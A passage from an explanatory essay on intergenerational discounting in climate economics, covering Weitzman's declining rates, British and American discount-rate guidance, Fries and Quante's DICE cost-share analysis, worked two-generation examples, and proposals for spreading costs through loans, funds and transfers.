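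The median carbon price for 2020 across all runs was around $100 a ton, according to the German science news service idw. That is half the price for the "median economist", a hypothetical person who holds the median values of both ρ and η. Many real economists are well above the median on at least one of the two, and a high value of either lowers the price. The $100 is the figure that half the profession would find too high and half too low.

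### Why the rate falls with time

Weitzman's argument for averaging discount factors implies that a planner who is uncertain about the right discount rate should use a lower rate for the distant future than for the near future. Suppose the planner thinks the right consumption discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for all time.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
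|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.00005 | 0.068 | 1.3% |

A planner who averaged the rates would use 3% and give a cost a hundred years from now a weight of 0.050. Averaging the weights instead gives 0.187, nearly four times as much, and almost all of it comes from the 1% rate. The constant rate that would give the same average weight, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate, starts at 3% and falls towards 1% as the horizon lengthens.

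Under constant discounting, each century of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. Under this schedule, the first century multiplies it by 0.187 and the second by 0.36. A planner who restarts the schedule in a hundred years will therefore want to change the plan, a problem Ramsey avoided by using a constant rate. Changing the plan is reasonable if people have learned in the meantime that the rate is 5%. If they have learned nothing, it is inconsistent to depart from the original schedule.

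The certainty-equivalent rate falls over time only if the uncertainty is persistent. If the discount rate jumped at random between 1% and 5% every year, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the certainty-equivalent rate would stay at 2.98%. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, looked for persistence in British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and too short-lived to make the rate fall much. They found a substantial decline, of 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, only when they allowed for the possibility that growth would settle at a permanently lower level.

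Averaging makes sense when the planner is unsure of a fact, such as future growth, but it is harder to justify when experts disagree about values. If one economist thinks ρ should be zero and another thinks it should be 3%, no later discovery will show which was right. The average also depends on how much weight each opinion gets. Weitzman gave every economist in his survey equal weight, a choice that Drupp and colleagues call controversial.

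### Britain's Green Book

The British government's manual for appraising public projects is the Green Book. Its discount rate in February 2026 was 3.5%, and HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the parts:

0.5% (pure time preference) + 1% (catastrophic risk) + 1 × 2% (η times growth) = 3.5%.

The Treasury lowers its discount rate over time because the parameters are uncertain. It uses 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. A cost 100 years away is therefore discounted for 30 years at 3.5%, 45 years at 3% and 25 years at 2.5%, which gives it a weight of 0.051, compared with 0.032 at a constant 3.5%.

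For projects that last more than 50 years, the Treasury also asks officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. The guidance cites the Stern Review's view that discounting for pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a project transfers wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. Leaving it out raises the weight after a century to 0.077, so a cost of £1 billion in a hundred years counts as £77 million today instead of £51 million. The Treasury treats the £26 million difference as an estimate of the transfer that pure time preference causes.

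The Treasury discounts health benefits at a lower rate, which starts at 1.5%. It leaves out η times growth because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people get richer. A health benefit a century away therefore has a weight of 0.28, more than five times that of an ordinary benefit at the same date.

In December 2025 the government asked Freeman and Groom, who had both worked on the two expert surveys, to review the discount rate. They kept pure time preference at 0.5% but raised η to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5%, because the old figure of 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999. They also subtracted 0.5 points for the risk of rare economic disasters. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, foreign guidelines and a new survey.

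Freeman and Groom then added 1% for the risk of ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be largest when the economy is doing well. This equals the Treasury's allowance for catastrophe, but the justification is new. They objected that the Treasury had combined existential risk, individual mortality and the chance of a project becoming obsolete in its allowance without saying how much each contributed. Their 1% is a compromise between the roughly 0.5% that their welfare model supports and the 1.9% that market data suggest.

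For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparation, Freeman and Groom subtract 0.5 percentage points instead, giving a rate of 1.5%. This raises the weight after a century from 0.078 to 0.34. How a planner classifies a project can therefore matter more than the whole dispute over pure time preference. Barrage and Nordhaus, for example, treated emissions cuts as a risky investment rather than as insurance.

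The government has since lowered the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). The effect on distant costs depends on the rates for later years. Cutting the rate only for the first 30 years raises the weight of a cost a century away from 0.051 to 0.059. The full schedule that Freeman and Groom recommended (3%, then 2.5% and 2.25%) raises it to 0.078.

### Discount rates in the United States

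American rates have changed more sharply, and the official social cost of carbon has changed with them. Guidance from 2003 told federal agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The higher rate was an estimate of the pre-tax return on private capital. Nesje and colleagues note that moving from 3% to 7% in the first Trump administration's calculations reduced the social cost of carbon by a factor of seven. The same change reduces the weight of a cost a hundred years away by a factor of 45. The overall effect is smaller because much of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide comes sooner. New York State instead cut its rate from 3% to 2% and raised its social cost of carbon from $40 to $125.

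In November 2023 the White House budget office replaced the two federal rates with a default of 2%. Groom, quoted in the University of Exeter's *Philosophy aligns with economics on how to value future generations*, expected the agreement between philosophers and economists to help build support for the new guidance. But in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 guidance. The discount rate also affects less federal climate policy now, because the legal finding that had allowed the government to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act since 2009 ended in early 2026, as Manski notes in *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026).

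The table compares the weights on a cost 100 years away, using yearly compounding as governments do.

| Rate | Weight after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Median of surveyed economists and US default from 2023 (2%) | 0.138 |
| Green Book, February 2026 | 0.051 |
| Green Book without pure time preference | 0.077 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | 0.078 |
| Freeman and Groom, insurance against disasters | 0.34 |
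| US guidance of 2003, lower rate (3%) | 0.052 |
| US guidance of 2003, higher rate (7%) | 0.001 |

The British and American figures are not fully comparable with the surveyed 2% because the surveyed rate contains no premium for risk. Freeman and Groom also start from 2%, but they give the future less weight in ordinary projects, mainly because they add 1% for risk.

### Choosing a policy without choosing a rate

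Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to set one discount rate for each combination of risk and project length, and to stop testing alternative rates. They argue that a present value should reflect the government's single best view of social welfare. Officials would discuss fairness between generations separately, using a year-by-year list of undiscounted costs and benefits.

Manski thinks economists who commit to one rate express more certainty than they have, because the debate over the right rate is unresolved and may reflect a disagreement about values. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal also think some of these disagreements are permanent, and they propose ways to combine competing theories of welfare.

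Manski prefers to consider a range of rates and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a method he applied to climate policy with Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the one the planner would have chosen knowing the right rate.

Suppose that a programme costs 20 units today and prevents a loss of 100 units in a century, and that the government can carry out any fraction of it. At a discount rate of 1%, the benefit is worth 36.8 units today, so doing nothing would forgo a gain of 16.8. At 5%, the benefit is worth only 0.7 units, so carrying out the full programme would lose 19.3. Carrying out 46% of it limits the regret, or shortfall from the best choice, to about 9 units at either rate. A planner who averaged the two discount factors would do nothing, because the benefit would be worth 18.7 units, less than the cost.

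With this method, the planner doesn't have to decide how likely each rate is or how much weight each expert deserves. But the answer depends heavily on the ends of the interval. If the planner widens it to the survey's full range of 0 to 10%, the best fraction rises from 46% to 80%, because at a rate of zero the full programme gains 80 units. A single economist with an extreme view can therefore change the policy, even if everyone else agrees on 2%. The planner must still choose which rates to take seriously, although people may find it easier to agree on that than on a single rate.

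DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad combined the interval of rates with several competing climate models. Manski acknowledges that they measured welfare by discounted world output, which ignores how income is distributed among people alive at the same time.

### Patience and concern for strangers

Experts' values may also differ from the public's. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski argues that a democracy's welfare function should express the preferences people actually hold, including their views about equity. Economists trying to respect public preferences have often looked at saving and interest rates, which reveal how patient people are about their own consumption. Psychologists have now tested whether such patience is closely related to concern for future generations.

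Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, studied 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured how much less the students valued rewards that came later and benefits that went to socially distant people. Students who discounted less on either measure cared more about future generations, but concern for socially distant people was the stronger predictor.

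This supports the objection to Nordhaus's approach that how much people save for themselves is a poor guide to how much they care about strangers. But the study does not give a value for ρ, and undergraduates may not be typical of the public.

A person who discounts for social distance might give nearly equal weight to people born in 2200 and in 2300, because both are strangers to us to roughly the same degree. Arrow's model, in which each generation gives the same reduced weight to everyone who comes later, would fit this pattern better than a constant ρ would.

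## Who pays along the optimal path of DICE

A discount rate determines how much people today should give up for the future, but you can't read directly from it what each generation ends up paying. Fries and Quante rebuilt DICE-2016, found the policy that maximises discounted utility, and calculated each generation's cost share (abatement plus damage, as a percentage of GDP). On this optimal path, later generations have higher cost shares than earlier ones.

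Fries and Quante's version of DICE moves in yearly steps over 500 years, so the planner chooses 499 separate abatement rates. They found that a much simpler policy comes close to the best one. In this policy, the planner chooses only the year when abatement reaches 100%, and abatement rises in a straight line until then.

In a companion paper, *Concepts from Mathematical Finance for Assessing and Achieving Intergenerationally Equitable Climate Mitigation*, Fries (2023) calculated that costs on the optimal path average about 3.2% of GDP and that damage accounts for nine tenths of these costs. He discounted costs and GDP at only 1.5% a year, so the average gives a lot of weight to later centuries.

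Damage makes up most of the cost, so cost shares mostly follow the temperature. The table below applies DICE-2016's damage formula (0.24 × T² per cent of output) to optimal paths from *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?* (Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2020). The last two columns keep DICE's economy but replace its climate equations with ones that match detailed climate models.

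| Year | Warming, DICE-2016 | Damage, share of output | Warming, updated climate | Damage, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.0°C | 0.25% | 1.2°C | 0.36% |
| 2050 | 2.0°C | 1.0% | 2.0°C | 0.95% |
| 2100 | 3.5°C | 2.9% | 2.95°C | 2.1% |

Damage as a share of output rises nearly twelvefold in eighty years with the original climate equations and about sixfold with the updated ones. Later generations therefore still lose a larger share of output after the correction, but DICE-2016 overstates how much larger.

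Much of the intergenerational inequality would exist without the optimisation, so Fries and Quante's statement that the optimisation "creates intergenerational inequality" is misleading. Fries estimates that past emissions, which no policy can undo, account for about a quarter of the 3.2%. The optimisation does leave later generations with higher cost shares, but it also reduces the damage they suffer compared with current policies. In *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) project that damage in 2100 will be 4.4% of output under current policies and 2.3% under the optimal one.

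### The last unit of abatement

Suppose the planner cuts emissions slightly more in year s. Abatement costs rise in that year only, while damage falls in all later years. With w_t for the combined weight in year t, the condition for an optimum is

w_s × (extra abatement cost in year s) = ∫ w_t × (damage avoided in year t) dt,

where the integral runs over all years from s onwards.

Dividing both sides by the left side gives a function of time,

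γ(t) = w_t × (damage avoided in year t) / [w_s × (extra abatement cost in year s)],

which adds up to 1 over all later years. It is never negative, because extra abatement does not increase later damage in the model. A function with these two properties is a probability density. If we pick one dollar of the weighted benefit at random, γ(t) tells us how likely it is to arise around year t. Away from the optimum the total differs from 1, and a total above 1 means that the planner is cutting too little.

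The mean of this density is the average delay between paying for abatement and benefiting from it, which Fries and Quante put at about 70 years in DICE-2016. Someone who pays for abatement at forty will therefore die before most of the benefit arrives. At the optimum, the planner balances a small loss to one set of people against a small gain to another.

In a simplified case, an extra ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet immediately and permanently, and each later generation loses the same small share of its output. With a constant population, the weighted damage then falls at the rate ρ + (η − 1)g. At 2% growth, DICE-2016's values of ρ = 1.5% and η = 1.45 make this rate 2.4% a year, so the mean delay is 1/0.024, or about 42 years. The delay in DICE is longer, partly because warming takes time and partly because extra warming does more harm when the world is already hot.

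With the Stern Review's values, the rate in this simplified case is only 0.1%, so the mean delay would be 1,000 years, or about 230 years if the calculation stopped after five centuries. The average delay is therefore longer when the planner gives more weight to distant generations. The 70-year delay shows that the people who pay and the people who benefit are mostly different, but it does not show that the planner neglects later people.

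DICE-2016 also makes the delay too long. Dietz and colleagues added 100 billion tons of carbon to the atmosphere in several economic models and in 256 combinations of climate-science models. Warming peaked after about ten years in the climate-science models and after 180 years in DICE-2016. With this corrected, the average delay would be shorter but still several decades, because damage continues for as long as the warming does.

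Dietz and colleagues varied only the speed of warming. When they moved peak warming from about 10 to 112 years after the emissions, the optimal carbon price for 2020 fell from $27 to $18 per ton of carbon dioxide. Slower warming also made the price more sensitive to discounting. Switching from DICE's ρ and η to Stern's raised the price by 68% with the long delay, compared with 50% with the short one.

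### Two generations

Fries and Quante argue that the cost shares are unequal because the planner balances changes in cost without considering its level. A small example helps test this explanation and separate the effect of discounting from that of diminishing marginal utility.

The first generation has an income of 100 and the second has 200. The first spends x on abatement, and the second suffers damage of 40 − 8√x, so each further unit of spending prevents less damage than the one before. Utility is logarithmic. With a discount factor of β on the second generation's utility, the planner maximises

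ln(100 − x) + β ln(160 + 8√x).

One more unit of abatement spending prevents 4/√x units of damage, so the optimality condition is

1/(100 − x) = β × (4/√x) / (160 + 8√x).

| Policy | Abatement spending (x) | Consumption, first generation | Consumption, second generation | Cost share, first generation | Cost share, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 0 | 100 | 160 | 0% | 20% |
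| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 1.4 | 98.6 | 169.3 | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 4.6 | 95.4 | 177.2 | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Equal cost shares | 8.4 | 91.6 | 183.2 | 8.4% | 8.4% |

With β = 0.5, the planner stops spending when one more unit would prevent 3.4 units of damage. The second generation consumes about 1.7 times as much as the first, so a unit matters 0.58 times as much to them, and the discount factor then halves its value. Multiplying 3.4 by 0.58 and 0.5 gives about 1, so the benefit about equals the one unit spent.

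Without discounting, the gap between the two cost shares falls from 14 percentage points to just under 7, so discounting accounts for about half of it. The rest remains because the planner stops once an extra unit of spending prevents 1.86 units of damage to people who consume 1.86 times as much. To equalise the shares, the first generation would have to keep spending until an extra unit prevented only 1.38 units of damage to people who consume twice as much. The second generation would then gain only 0.69 units of utility for each unit the first generation loses through the last bit of spending.

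Requiring equal shares lowers total utility only slightly, because quite different divisions of the cost produce similar totals near the optimum. The loss is equivalent to taking about 0.7% of one generation's consumption with β = 1, and about 3.4% of the first generation's consumption with β = 0.5.

The example mostly supports Fries and Quante's explanation. The level of costs affects the policy only through marginal utility, and the effect is small here too. With β = 0.5, if the second generation suffers another 40 units of unavoidable damage, its cost share rises from 15% to 34%, but the planner raises abatement spending only from 1.4 to 2.2.

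### When interest rates are random

A planner may also revise the policy as interest rates change. To study this, Fries and Quante made the rate of pure time preference random. They used the Hull-White process, which banks use to model interest rates:

dρ = (θ(t) − aρ) dt + σ dW.

Here dW is a random shock and σ is its size, which they set at 0.3 percentage points for a typical year. The other term pulls the rate back towards a long-run level determined by θ(t). They set a at 0.02, so half of any deviation disappears in about 35 years. They simulated 10,000 paths of the rate. After a century, one rate in a hundred is below −1% and one in a hundred is above 5%.

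If the planner has to fix the policy in advance, each generation's utility is the same whatever path the random rates take. Expected welfare is then the sum of utilities, each multiplied by the average discount factor for its date, so randomness affects the result only through those averages. By Weitzman's argument, random rates raise the average discount factor and would lead the planner to cut emissions sooner. Fries and Quante removed this effect by choosing θ(t) so that the average discount factors matched those of the original model, which left the optimal emissions path unchanged.

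They then let the planner adjust abatement to the current rate. In each year, the share of emissions prevented is

μ_t = μ_0 + (a_0 + a_1 ρ_t) t,

up to a maximum of 100%. The best value of a_1 was negative, meaning that the planner cuts emissions more slowly when rates are high. On average, abatement was lower than in the original model, emissions were higher, and cost shares in later years were considerably higher. Some simulated paths were much worse than the average. The effect grew when Fries and Quante made rates more volatile, and it disappeared when they set a_1 to zero.

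The two-generation example shows how reacting to the rate can increase later damage. Suppose β will be either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability. A planner who must decide before learning β uses the average of 0.5 and spends 1.4, which prevents 9.3 units of damage. A planner who can wait spends 0.4 if β is low, preventing 4.8 units, and 2.8 if β is high, preventing 13.4. On average, the planner who waits spends more (1.6) but prevents slightly less damage (9.1 units). Because abatement has diminishing returns, the extra spending when β is high prevents less damage than the planner allows by spending less when β is low.

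The second generation's expected cost share rises only from 15.3% to 15.4%, but it is 17.6% if β turns out to be low. Waiting is still better by the planner's own standard, because the planner could have spent 1.4 in both cases and chose not to. The extra damage occurs when the planner gives the second generation little weight. Average damage falls by about 6% if it is multiplied by the discount factor before averaging.

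In a 2025 conference abstract, Fries and Quante note that a policy that reacts to interest rates can represent repeated recalculation of the optimal path. The experiment has some practical relevance because governments revise their discount rates, as the United States did in 2023 and 2025. If governments delay emissions cuts whenever the rate is high, later generations may bear more of the cost than they would in a single calculation at the average rate.

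It is less clear why pure time preference should behave like a market interest rate. If ρ expresses a moral judgement about people born later, there is no obvious reason for it to drift up and down for decades or become negative. Fries and Quante point out that, for given growth, a random ρ is equivalent to a random consumption discount rate. But that rate can also rise because growth is faster. Later generations would then be richer in the futures where the planner cuts less, so a higher cost share would be easier to defend. Fries and Quante's random changes in ρ do not include this link between growth and the discount rate.

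### Whether equal cost shares are fair

Fries and Quante measure costs against GDP because a richer generation can afford to pay more. Economists also measure national debt against GDP, and *Fair Share of GDP to Mitigate Climate Change Costs (according to DICE)* (Fries, 2024) gives NATO's spending target of 2% of GDP as another example. Fries and Quante accept that other measures can be reasonable, and that a planner who gives priority to the worst off, or who wants everyone to have enough, would choose a different one.

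The most common objection is that later generations in DICE are much richer, so they can bear a larger burden. Measuring costs as a share of income already partly accounts for this, because a generation with five times the income pays five times as much at the same share. The objection has to be that richer people should pay a larger share of their income.

Economists have long debated a similar question about taxes. The principle of equal sacrifice holds that every taxpayer should lose the same amount of utility. Under logarithmic utility (η = 1), this requires everyone to pay the same share of income. If η is above 1, the rich must pay a larger share, and if it is below 1, a smaller one. Young points out in *Progressive Taxation and the Equal Sacrifice Principle* that many plausible utility functions imply that the rich should pay a smaller share.

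With DICE-2016's η of 1.45, equal sacrifice means that richer generations bear costs equal to a larger share of their consumption. If consumption grows at 2% a year, people in 2100 will consume about five times as much as people in 2020, and would lose the same utility if their cost share were about twice as high. But damage as a share of output rises sixfold even with the updated climate equations, so growth justifies only part of the increase by this standard.

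A defender of the optimal path can reply that equal sacrifice is the wrong goal, because equal cost shares make consumption less equal. People in 2100 would be far better off than people today even after paying their larger share. In the two-generation example, the first generation is the poorer one under every policy in the table, so a planner who cared only about the poorer generation would ask the first to pay nothing.

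In a column for Project Syndicate, the economist Bradford DeLong argues that anyone who appeals to diminishing marginal utility in this way should also apply it to people alive today. Critics of climate action say that $70 per person matters more to us than $500 will matter to the richer people of 2100. DeLong compares rich countries, with incomes of around $40,000, to the poorer half of the world, with incomes below $6,000. By the critics' reasoning, a $500 tax on someone in a rich country would be worthwhile if it raised a poor person's income by as little as $70. Logarithmic utility gives a similar figure, $75, for someone living on $6,000. The critics could accept this conclusion and still be right about climate policy.

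The people who benefit from abatement may also be poorer than those who pay for it, which is why Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, compared abatement to foreign aid. Because DICE has only one region, a cost share for the whole world doesn't show such differences. If the world lost 2.9% of its output in 2100 and half of that loss fell on countries with a tenth of world output, those countries would lose 14.5% of theirs. Fries and Quante acknowledge that the model leaves out regional inequality.

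A cost share also doesn't reflect who caused the costs, since a dollar people spend on cutting their own emissions counts the same as a dollar they lose because of someone else's. As an alternative, Fries applies the principle that polluters should pay and divides all discounted costs by all future emissions. This gives about $500 per ton of carbon dioxide, or $350 without the damage from past emissions. The average social cost of carbon in the same model is about $45. Much of the gap probably comes from discounting, since Fries discounts costs at 1.5%, while the social cost of carbon uses the full consumption discount rate. If each generation paid in proportion to its emissions, people living before the transition to clean energy would bear far more of the cost than people living after it.

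Measuring costs year by year can also exaggerate the differences between people whose lives overlap, so Fries and Quante calculated lifetime averages for people born in different years. Under DICE-2016's damage formula, if warming rose steadily, someone who lived from 2020 to 2100 would face average damage of about 1.3% of output, compared with 0.25% in the year they were born and 2.9% in the year they died. Averaging over lifetimes narrows the gap between parents and children but does little to the gap between people born centuries apart.

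### If the damage estimates are too low

All these cost shares depend on a damage function that relates losses to a single global average temperature. *The mortality cost of carbon* says that Nordhaus fitted the DICE-2016 curve to 26 studies, most of which he gave little weight. Only some of the studies included deaths from climate change. CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong* (2026) reports a broader criticism from researchers associated with the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, who argue that widely used economic models spread damage smoothly over time and leave out shocks, tipping points and failures that trigger one another.

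Fries and Quante agree that the damage function needs improvement. They say they wanted to introduce methods for studying the distribution of costs, which other researchers can apply to more detailed models. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means their percentages are only illustrations.

If the planner knew about it, higher damage would not necessarily make the cost shares much more unequal. In the two-generation example with β = 0.5, doubling the damage function to 80 − 16√x raises the first generation's cost share from 1.4% to 5.7% and the second's from 15.3% to 20.9%. The gap grows by only about one percentage point, because abatement now prevents more damage and the planner spends four times as much on it.

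Similarly, when Barrage and Nordhaus raised the damage estimate for DICE-2023, damage in 2100 on the optimal path fell to 2.3% of output, from the 2.9% calculated above for DICE-2016. The new climate equations also contributed to the fall.

Barrage and Nordhaus note that the studies behind their new estimates mostly leave out extreme events, biodiversity loss and social unrest. To allow for missing damage, they add half a per cent of output at 3°C of warming, a figure based on their judgement, and they warn that the formula is unsuitable above 4°C. In an alternative calculation, they use damage of 9% of output at 3°C, about three times their main figure.

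An underestimate of the damage is much worse for later generations if the planner acts on it. Suppose the true damage in the example is 80 − 16√x, but the planner believes the original formula and spends only 1.4. The first generation still pays 1.4% of its income, but the second loses 31%, compared with 21% if the planner had known the true formula.

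## Spreading the cost by loans, transfers and limits

In DICE, each generation pays for its own abatement and suffers the damage that occurs in its lifetime. Real governments can also borrow to build wind farms and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt, or collect money now for later damage. Several proposals use these methods to share the cost of climate change differently without changing how people value or discount their own consumption.

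### Repaying abatement over 60 years

Fries and Quante divide each year's abatement cost into 60 equal loans, one due in each of the next 60 years. The loans carry interest at 1.5%, the model's rate of pure time preference. A dollar borrowed for 30 years grows to about $1.57, and discounting that sum at 1.5% brings it back to one dollar, so the loans don't change the present value of the abatement cost.

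Even so, the loans speed up abatement under the optimal policy and lower costs in the far future without raising them much in the near future. They also make very high costs less likely when interest rates are random and the planner adjusts abatement to them. Near-future generations still bear a high burden because they repay the loans and live with damage that the extra abatement comes too late to prevent.

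Fries and Quante attribute the effect to timing. If consumption grows at 2% a year, DICE-2016's combined weight on future payments falls by 4.4% a year, while the debt grows at only 1.5%. Averaged over the 60 repayments, a dollar of abatement then costs the planner only 47 cents, because the people repaying the debt are richer and the interest rate is low.

If the loans carried 4.4% interest, the weighted cost would return to one dollar and borrowing would give the planner almost no reason to abate faster. The model allows the interest rate on loans to exceed the discount rate, but Fries and Quante left out this extra charge.

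### A penalty on damage above 3% of GDP

The second change makes large damage count for more than its actual size. If D is a year's damage, the model replaces it with

effective damage = D × F(D/GDP),

where the factor F is 1 as long as damage is below 3% of GDP and takes a different value above that.

The market value of a promised payment allows for the chance that the borrower will default. *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation* (2020) points out that nobody can default on environmental damage that people have to repair. Somebody must find the money, and very large sums are harder to secure than ordinary ones. Very large future costs may therefore deserve a discount factor above 1, which means that they count for more than the same costs today.

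The article prints the value of F above the threshold as 10%. Taken literally, this would shrink large damage to a tenth of its size, but according to the supplement, F can exceed 1 for large costs. The figure could mean a factor of 10 or a surcharge of 10%. Suppose damage would otherwise stay just above 3% of output, starting a century from now. With DICE-2016's values and 2% growth, a tenfold penalty would weigh more than losing a whole year's consumption today, while a 10% surcharge would weigh about as much as losing 1% of it. Fries and Quante write that the penalty effectively limits costs to 3%, which fits a factor of 10 better.

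With the penalty, the planner cuts emissions faster, and later generations' cost shares stay near 3%. People alive today still have the lowest cost shares, partly because abatement cannot reach a high level immediately. When interest rates are random, some paths exceed the limit, and even the average lifetime cost share does not stay strictly below 3%.

Fries and Quante call 3% "an illustrative benchmark rather than a normative prescription". Because damage in DICE depends only on warming, the limit also amounts to a temperature target. Under DICE-2016's formula, damage reaches 3% of output at about 3.5°C, which the unmodified optimal path reaches only in 2100. Under the main damage estimate in DICE-2023, the same limit corresponds to about 3°C, and under Barrage and Nordhaus's alternative estimate of 9% at 3°C, to 1.7°C. A limit on cost shares thus becomes stricter when damage estimates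 rise. But a government that wanted to keep warming to 2°C could adopt that target directly, without a penalty whose size is hard to justify.

### Equal contributions to a fund

Fries, working alone, proposed a more direct way to equalise cost shares. Every year, the world pays a fixed share of GDP into a fund that earns interest and covers the costs of both abatement and damage. If the fund runs out, the generation alive at the time pays the rest. Fries found that contributing about 2.4% of GDP a year is enough to cover all costs in DICE-2016.

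People can't consume the money once it is in the fund, so spending it on early abatement costs them nothing further. The planner therefore immediately raises abatement from 3% of emissions to around 50%. Contributions exceed costs for about fifty years and build up a reserve, which later generations use up. GDP is 0.4% lower than in the standard model at first, but it soon benefits from reduced damage.

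The required contribution changes little at low discount rates, from 2.43% of GDP at a rate of 0.5% to 2.23% at 2.5%. At higher rates, the planner again postpones abatement, damage grows, and the contribution rises, reaching 4.64% at a rate of 4%.

A carbon price can't replace the contribution from GDP. Fries shows that no price would raise enough revenue to cover all costs in DICE, because raising the price cuts emissions, which lowers the fund's income more than it lowers costs. If emissions fell to zero, the fund would receive nothing, but people would still have to pay for abatement and for damage from past emissions.

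### Climate policy that makes everyone better off

People who emit carbon dioxide impose costs on others without paying for them. Economists call this an externality, and it usually means that society is wasting resources. If preventing a ton of emissions costs less than the damage that ton would cause, the people spared the damage could compensate those who pay to prevent it and still come out ahead.

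Laurence Kotlikoff, Felix Kubler and colleagues calculated how this could work between generations in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (2021). Their model has 55 overlapping age groups, each of which cares only about its own lifetime consumption. They looked for the carbon tax and transfers that would raise every generation's welfare by the same percentage, with that percentage as large as possible. This method doesn't require a judgement about how much one generation's utility counts against another's, although people in the model still discount within their own lives.

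In a 2019 working-paper version that uses Nordhaus's damage function, the best tax starts at $30 per ton of carbon dioxide and rises by 1.5% a year. Combined with transfers between generations, it makes everyone better off by the equivalent of 0.73% more consumption. Governments spread the gain evenly by giving early generations up to 1.2% of their lifetime consumption and taking up to 8.1% from later ones. Without the transfers, current generations would lose up to 0.84%, while later ones would gain up to 7.5%.

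If damage is six times as large, the tax starts at $70 and everyone gains almost 5%. However, some later generations pay half of their lifetime consumption in transfers. They still gain because they would lose even more to unchecked warming.

In *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (2024), Kotlikoff, Kubler and two colleagues divided the world into regions. In their model, a global carbon tax with transfers that vary by region and generation makes everyone more than 4% better off. Even large regions achieve little by acting alone.

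The philosopher John Broome makes a similar argument in *Climate Matters* (2012). People today can cut emissions without any sacrifice by consuming as much as before and investing less in other things. Their descendants then inherit fewer roads and factories but a better climate, and are better off overall. Broome still thinks it would be better for people today to make a sacrifice, because the resources they gave up would do more good in the future. He defends the policy without sacrifice as second best, since governments may never agree to the best one.

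The table below extends the two-generation example from the previous section to compare these policies. The first generation has 100 units to consume, and the second has 200 before damage of 40 − 8√x. Suppose that each unit the first generation takes out of ordinary investment reduces the second generation's consumption by two units. Every policy except the first spends 4 units on abatement, which prevents 16 units of damage. The last two columns give the increase in total utility for two values of the discount factor β.

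| Policy | Consumption, first generation | Consumption, second generation | Gain at β = 1 | Gain at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | 100 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Abatement without sacrifice | 100 | 168 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Equal percentage gains | 102.2 | 163.6 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| Abatement with sacrifice | 96 | 176 | 0.054 | 0.007 |

Without sacrifice, the first generation pays for abatement by investing 4 units less. The second generation loses 8 units from the lower investment but is still 8 units better off overall because of the abatement. For both generations to gain 2.2%, as in Kotlikoff and colleagues' approach, the first must also consume 2.2 units that it would otherwise have invested. With sacrifice, the first generation pays for abatement by consuming less.

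Broome's ranking holds at β = 1. Each unit the first generation gives up provides two units for the second, which consumes about 1.7 times as much, so the sacrifice raises total utility. At β = 0.5, the second generation's gain counts for half as much, and sacrifice becomes the worst of the three abatement policies. This does not contradict Broome's position, because he rejects pure time preference. A planner who discounts heavily has no reason to share his preference for sacrifice, but should still prefer any of the three policies to doing nothing.

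### Keeping a fixed share and passing on the rest

Another approach is to agree on principles for dividing income between generations and then work out which rules satisfy them. Algaba, Moreno-Ternero and colleagues (2026), in *Intergenerational geometric transfers of income*, do this for an endless sequence of generations, each with some income of its own. They want a rule with these properties:

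- Feasibility: generations together receive no more than their total income.
- Scale invariance: the unit in which people measure income makes no difference.
- Independence of a future income: a change in one generation's income does not affect what earlier generations receive.
- Consistency: if earlier generations take their allotments and leave the rest to the present one, applying the rule afresh changes nothing for the present or the future.
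- Continuity: a small change in incomes, added up over all generations, causes only a small change in the allotments.

Algaba and colleagues prove that only geometric rules have all five. Under a geometric rule, each generation adds its inheritance to its own income, keeps a share λ and passes on the rest. If the rule must also work the same way whatever the date, λ is the same for every generation, and generation i receives

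λ × [r_i + (1 − λ) r_(i−1) + (1 − λ)² r_(i−2) + …],

where r_i is its own income. At λ = 0.8, a generation that comes into one extra unit keeps 0.8, the next gets 0.16 and the one after that gets 0.032.

In the cake economy, where the only income is a stock that the first generation finds, these principles lead to the same result as discounted utilitarianism, although they do not refer to discounting. Each generation consumes the same fraction, λ, of what is left. With generations of thirty years, λ = 0.26 matches ρ = 1% and η = 1. The principles do not determine λ, so they do not settle the question at issue in debates about ρ. They even allow λ = 0, where every generation passes on everything and nobody ever consumes.

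Algaba and colleagues contrast their result with Diamond's, in which reasonable principles contradict one another. The comparison is a little generous to their result, because none of their principles requires equal treatment of generations. Geometric rules transfer income only from earlier generations to later ones, so they exclude the compensation that Kotlikoff and colleagues use to make everyone better off.

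The theorem also assumes that total income over all generations is finite, which excludes an economy that grows forever, and that money passed on earns no return. It is therefore more useful for dividing a fixed stock, such as the carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit, than for deciding how much a growing economy should save.

### The German climate decision of 2021

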